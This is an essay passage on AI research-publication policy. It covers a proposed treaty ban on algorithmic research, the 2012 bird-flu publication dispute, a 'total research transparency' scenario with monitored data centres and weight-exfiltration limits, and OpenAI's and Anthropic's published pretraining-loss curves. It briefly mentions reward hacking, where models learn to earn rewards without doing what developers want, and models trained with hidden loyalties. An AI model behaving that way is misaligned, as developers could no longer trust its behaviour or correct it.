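Critics can also object that a research ban, even if it worked, would let a small council decide which questions scientists may study. The council's first two members would be the governments with the largest AI industries. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the treaty's powers, but answer that the present course is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That answer is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly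 soon, since to anyone else the ban means a certain loss of freedom to prevent a speculative danger. In the United States, such a ban would also face the constitutional objections to prior restraint.

The ban could block safety research too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models both better behaved and far more useful. RAND cites it as an example of an insight that would have given a thief a lasting advantage. A cautious official could easily have banned it as an improvement to general-purpose AI, even though the treaty is meant to give safety researchers more time.

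### The influenza papers of 2012

Biologists have already tried to publish results while holding back methods. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin created forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. That December the U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals Science and Nature print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year.

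The recommendation lasted little more than three months. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details to the public-health laboratories that wanted them while keeping them from everyone else. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to Science.

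A board for AI papers would have a harder job than the biologists, who had two manuscripts to consider and could point to the mutations that made them dangerous. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, and a reviewer often can't tell from a small experiment whether an optimiser will save much compute in a large run. Withholding details of the virus research also could not hide that the virus could change in this way. Rival AI laboratories similarly learned what was possible from announcements about GPT-3 and o1.

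The case for secrecy is in one respect stronger in AI than in bird flu research, because publishing an efficient training method gives defenders little direct help against misuse. Health officials wanted to know the flu mutations so they could look for them in wild birds. People who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders rarely need to know which optimiser someone used to train a model. Publishing the method does, however, have large scientific benefits.

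### Publishing nearly everything

Plan A, part of a scenario called AI 2040, also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, one that limits how fast companies develop new algorithms. But the companies would publish nearly all the research they still did, including code, experiments and records of training runs, under a policy called total research transparency.

Companies would do this research in special data centres watched by American and Chinese monitors. Weights, much of the training data and a few settings would stay in a database that no person could read directly. Anyone could request everything else, or rent chips in the same building to run experiments on the newest models. To protect the weights, data could leave the data centre at no more than about one megabyte per second in total, and everyone could see what had left.

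The limit would slow the theft of weights far more than the theft of methods. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. Copying that much would take 11.6 days using the entire connection, and more than three years if the thief could use only 1 per cent of the traffic without being noticed. Copying Muon's dozen lines of code would take about a millisecond.

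The designers' main argument is that publishing methods allows outside scrutiny. If methods stay secret, the only experts who understand the newest systems work for the companies that the government is trying to regulate. Publication would let academics and rival companies check a developer's claims that its model is safe. It would also let far more people do safety research on the latest models, and make it difficult for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

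They also expect publication to weaken the race between companies. A company might think it unwise to make its models cleverer by letting them reason in a form that people can't read, but work on it anyway for fear that a rival would get there first. If companies could immediately see and copy each other's methods, they would have little to fear from a rival getting there first and little to gain from doing so themselves. This would require companies to publish nearly everything, because a company that could keep even a few good methods secret would still have a reason to look for them.

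The obvious drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. The designers guess that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under their plan. They guess 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure area and outsiders saw only edited reports, and 14 per cent if the researchers could not leave or communicate with outsiders. They say they are not security experts and these figures are very rough. They accept the extra leakage because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

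Total transparency could also discourage some safety research, since a company might avoid running tests if it could not hide embarrassing results. Leading companies would lose much of their advantage and would probably resist. The published methods would help anyone whose cluster the inspectors had missed.

Plan A and the treaty propose opposite policies on publication, but both would slow research and require the two governments to accept intrusive inspections. Neither gives a laboratory much guidance on what to publish before such an agreement exists. Publishing everything now would help unmonitored groups as much as anyone, but if only one laboratory or country stopped publishing, the others could continue.

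### Publishing results without methods

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a much smaller kind of disclosure in late 2026, which needed no treaty. On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and a recent model that produced important mathematical results at 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, though he can't say which abilities will appear. He wants companies to agree on limits that none will cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

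Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. This information is valuable to a government deciding how quickly to act, and OpenAI disclosed it without describing any training methods.

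Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which begins with the first Claude model in 2023. According to 机器之心, the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders therefore learned how far the company's private work was ahead of its products, which they would never learn from a rule about published models.

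The curves are hard to check or compare. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi says OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If one model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a passage of 250 tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 225 longer tokens will have a loss of 1.00. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how it was measured. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

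Results from Anthropic's models support Kaplan's objection that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan also warns that companies could game an official limit on loss, or meet it by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn rewards without doing what its developers want.

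Publishing results without methods still gives competitors information. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show rivals where OpenAI stands. They also show that pretraining can still improve quickly, even though, by thezvi's reading, OpenAI's base models barely advanced in the long period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A rival that had given up on pretraining now has a reason to reconsider it, though it still has to find the method itself.

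The published curves plot loss against time, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more chips. OpenAI credits long-term investment in both and, to a smaller extent, automation. If the companies also published the compute used for each model, regulators could see how quickly a compute threshold was becoming less effective. Rivals would learn a little more about what is possible without learning the methods.
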